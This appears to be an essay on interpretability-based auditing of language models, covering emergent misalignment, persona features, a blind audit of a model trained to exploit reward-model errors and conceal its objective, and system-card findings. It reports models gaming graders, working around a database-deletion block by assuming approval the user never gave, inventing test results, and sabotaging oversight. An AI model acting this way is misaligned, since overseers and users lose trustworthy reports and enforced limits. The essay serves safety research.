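In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and tested how far it extends (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

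The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on these answers and tested them on 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

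Training on each set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but training on the matching correct answers did not. When a model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

The rates vary with the data and the model. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code had a misalignment score above 10 percent. Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while remaining 99 percent coherent. That study used a less strict grader, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

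Turner and colleagues could also produce the effect with a very small change to the weights. They left the model as it was except for one matrix $W$, to which they added the product of two vectors:

$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}.$$

For an input $h$, the addition contributes $(a\cdot h)\,b$. This contribution is always along the direction $b$, and the input determines only its size and sign. An auditor who knew exactly which weights a developer had changed still could not assume that the effects would stay within one subject.

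### Persona features

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of a middle layer. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both versions on the test questions and compute how much each feature's average activation rises.
2. Take the 1,000 features that rise most.
3. Steer the model with each one, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token.
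4. Keep the ten features that control misalignment most strongly, without letting more than 10 percent of answers become incoherent.

The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

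Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with their other habits. Two further results fit this account. Reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer, also caused broad misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini, which is easier to explain if the training strengthens something the model already has. Some of the resulting models mentioned a different persona, such as a "bad boy", in their written reasoning.

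The features are localised in the sense that ten of the 2.1 million are enough to control much of the behaviour. But they are not modules, and nobody has identified a group of components that produces the toxic persona and does nothing else.

Steering also cannot show that the behaviour depends only on these features. Suppose fine-tuning adds 1 unit towards a harmful answer through the persona feature and 2 units by another route. Subtracting 3 units along the feature would cancel both, even though two-thirds of the effect came by the other route. A test of causal isolation would hold the ten features at their values from before fine-tuning and measure how much misalignment remained, which the steering experiments did not do.

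### Later accounts of the same effect

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used a similar comparison on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and brought misaligned models' rates of such answers almost back to their original levels.

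To find out where the features come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text related to them. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This is consistent with models learning these characters from human writing, but training a model without such stories would test it more directly.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that training on insecure code erodes the alignment a model acquired earlier. The weakened safety features that Vetter and colleagues found fit this view. But erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. It started with a misalignment score of 7 percent, which came from a few narrow failings.

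*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its personas distinct. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve how it answers questionnaires in each persona. If the assistant still became harmful, a shift towards a harmful persona would not require the loss of that ability. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model, one framework for explaining these effects, does not predict how coherent the new persona will be or whether that persona can fully explain the model's behaviour.

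An auditor would monitor different things under each of these accounts. If fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona, the auditor should look for features that become more active. If it erodes earlier training, features that become less active matter as much. If the personas are collapsing into one another, the auditor would need to measure how distinct they are, which no single feature would show.

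### Why an audit by subject would miss this

Because of emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on code can also change how it answers questions about money or health. If an auditor has certified separate modules for coding, health and finance, and a developer then fine-tunes the model on code, it is unsafe to recheck only the coding module and keep the other certificates.

The subject modules' contracts left out an input, the persona signal. Let $p$ be the strength of the signal and $m_k(q,p)$ the answer of subject module $k$ to question $q$. Tests of module $k$ at low $p$ don't show how it answers when $p$ is high. A sound contract would guarantee safe answers as long as $p$ stays below some limit, and another part of the audit would have to show that $p$ stays below that limit.

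This could also reduce the work of auditing, because a single guarantee about $p$ would support the contracts of every subject module. Monitoring a few features could then replace many separate checks for malicious behaviour, and it could also give early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers in sets of 6,000 examples, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active at 5 percent wrong answers, while misalignment scores were still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

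The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test, but it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests.

A single feature would not be enough, however. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none matched the effects of any one feature. The researchers also chose the ten features knowing which misbehaviour they were looking for. With the fine-tuning data alone, they could still find the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features among the 100 that rose most, but they did not know how to test which features cause an unknown misbehaviour.

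Auditors would still need to check behaviour subject by subject. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and briefly retrained it on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. Although its broad misalignment had almost gone, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. An auditor who monitored only persona features might have missed the insecure code.

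### A blind audit for a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an audit in which the right answer was known in advance. The researchers invented 52 errors that a reward model might make. A reward model is a second AI system that scores a model's answers during training. One invented error was giving high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in the dish.

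Researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models mistakenly favour 52 behaviours, then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal why. The model also exploited the five it had not practised. Because the behaviours were linked only by reward models supposedly liking them, the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

This objective would be hard to find by auditing subjects separately. An auditor checking recipes would see unwanted chocolate, and one checking poetry would see poems that end by discussing themselves. Each quirk would look harmless, but they have a worrying common cause that appears only when someone compares them across subjects.

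Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to its training data and found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed after more than 70 hours. On the fastest team, one researcher found the objective in 90 minutes. That researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, checked which sparse autoencoder features were active, and found one linked to documents about reward model errors.

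Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same sentence turned up such documents just as well. Another successful team used no sparse autoencoders and took about ten hours. In a different test, the features did provide information that the search missed. Searching the data with one of the model's chocolate-filled recipes returned only other recipes, but the features active as the model wrote the recipe included some about reward model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

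None of the four teams needed to divide the model into modules. The successful teams looked for evidence of a shared motive anywhere in the model, its answers or its training data. This was only one experiment, and Anthropic warns that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a similar model and its data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so outside researchers can compare auditing methods on it. But the hidden objective is now public, so a new blind audit would need a model with a different objective.

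### Interpretability before release

Anthropic has also used interpretability to assess models it planned to release. In February 2026, it experimented with several tools for Claude Opus 4.6, including sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive.

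More recent assessments use a natural language autoencoder, which turns the model's activations at a given token into a short text description. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, another Claude model reads a transcript together with these descriptions and looks for differences between what the model represents internally and what it writes. Claude then groups the findings by theme, and people review them.

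In one example, Opus 5 noticed that a receipt broke overlapping expense rules, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, it said it would report both and mention the overlap. The description of its activations at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. Its final report counted the receipt twice and didn't mention the overlap. In another case, Opus 5 worked around a block on deleting rows from a database. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it represented the user as having approved this, although the user had not.

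Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports similar cases. In a coding session, the model claimed that one version of a game-playing program "wins decisively" in its tests, although it had no way to run code. The descriptions indicated that it was inventing the results. Anthropic did not consider any of the patterns it found to be a sign of significant misalignment.

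These methods can reveal things that a transcript leaves out, but they offer limited assurance that nothing is wrong. In both assessments, Anthropic applied the method to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so a hidden motive that never caused suspicious behaviour would not have been examined. The activations also came mostly or entirely from early versions of the models, so some findings may not apply to the released versions. Because the investigator is a Claude model, it may share some of the blind spots of the model it examines.

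Neither of these analyses relied on dividing the model into modules. Claude grouped findings rather than components, and the earlier tools also work without module boundaries. In practice, auditors have looked for informative features or activations wherever they occur.

### Debuggability and limited guarantees

Partial modules might still support something less than a complete audit. One proposal aims for debuggability, meaning that when a model fails, an engineer would locate the mechanism responsible, change it predictably, and prove that the change preserves the right behaviour on a bounded set of inputs. Supporters reject global guarantees such as "this model will never produce harmful output". They compare a model to a web browser. Nobody can prove that a browser will never crash, but engineers can prove that particular routines handle memory safely.

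This view avoids several of the problems found so far. An explanation only has to be correct within its stated scope. Some parts of the model can belong to no module, and two analysts can find different circuits. A solver would also look for counterexamples, meaning inputs on which the behaviour occurs without the proposed mechanism, and these should reveal a hidden alternative route.

Emergent misalignment appears outside the area developers are working on, so a proof about coding prompts would not have covered the question about making quick money. Somani's certificate for the quotation-mark circuit has a similar limit, even though the task is simple. Auditors could instead prove limits on persona features, for instance that a given feature stays below some level on a defined set of inputs. That would be more relevant to safety, but someone would still have to define the inputs, and people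 can ask a deployed model anything.

### Complete reverse engineering

Some researchers have the more ambitious goal of explaining the whole network. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. They contrast this approach with starting from human concepts and looking for matching components.

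The best reason for the ambitious approach is that a model may use concepts nobody would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect. A hidden goal could likewise depend on something that no list of suspicious features includes, so only a nearly complete explanation of the model could justify claiming that no such goal exists. Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, also defends ambitious interpretability because he thinks a deeper understanding is more likely to remain valid when models change.

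Even the first step is still unsolved for large models. Goodfire's search leaves most prompts unexplained, and circuit analyses often conflict. Gao and colleagues suggest starting with narrow areas such as deception. Complete reverse engineering therefore remains a research goal, and an auditor could not apply it before the next release. Work towards it may still produce useful tools, which researchers can test on models with known defects, such as the one with the hidden objective.

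### Whether mechanisms are the right level

Sceptics doubt that oversight should depend on mechanisms. People are harmed by what a system does, and a model can do the same thing through several mechanisms, some of which act only when others fail. An overseer who traces one of them may learn little about what the system will do next. The blind audit gives this view some support, because one team succeeded without sparse autoencoders and a simple text search matched the fastest team's key discovery. A milder version is Neel Nanda's pragmatic interpretability, which accepts partial understanding but judges methods by how well they work on real models.

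The main reply is that the same behaviour can have different causes, and the cause affects what the model will do in new situations. A model that adds chocolate out of habit will probably do so only in recipes, while one that adds it to score well with reward models will exploit whatever error it learns about next. Behaviour can also change when a model detects a test. In one simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 responded well for many months to a user who had become dependent on it. According to Anthropic, descriptions of its activations suggested that it represented the exchange as a graded exercise, although neither side had mentioned grading. The transcript alone would have given an auditor little reason to ask whether the model would treat a real user the same way.

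This is a good argument for looking inside models, but it does not depend on modules. The auditor in the last example needed to know only that a signal was present, not which group of neurons produced it or where that group ended. Someone can therefore reject the sceptics' view and still doubt that an audit should proceed part by part.
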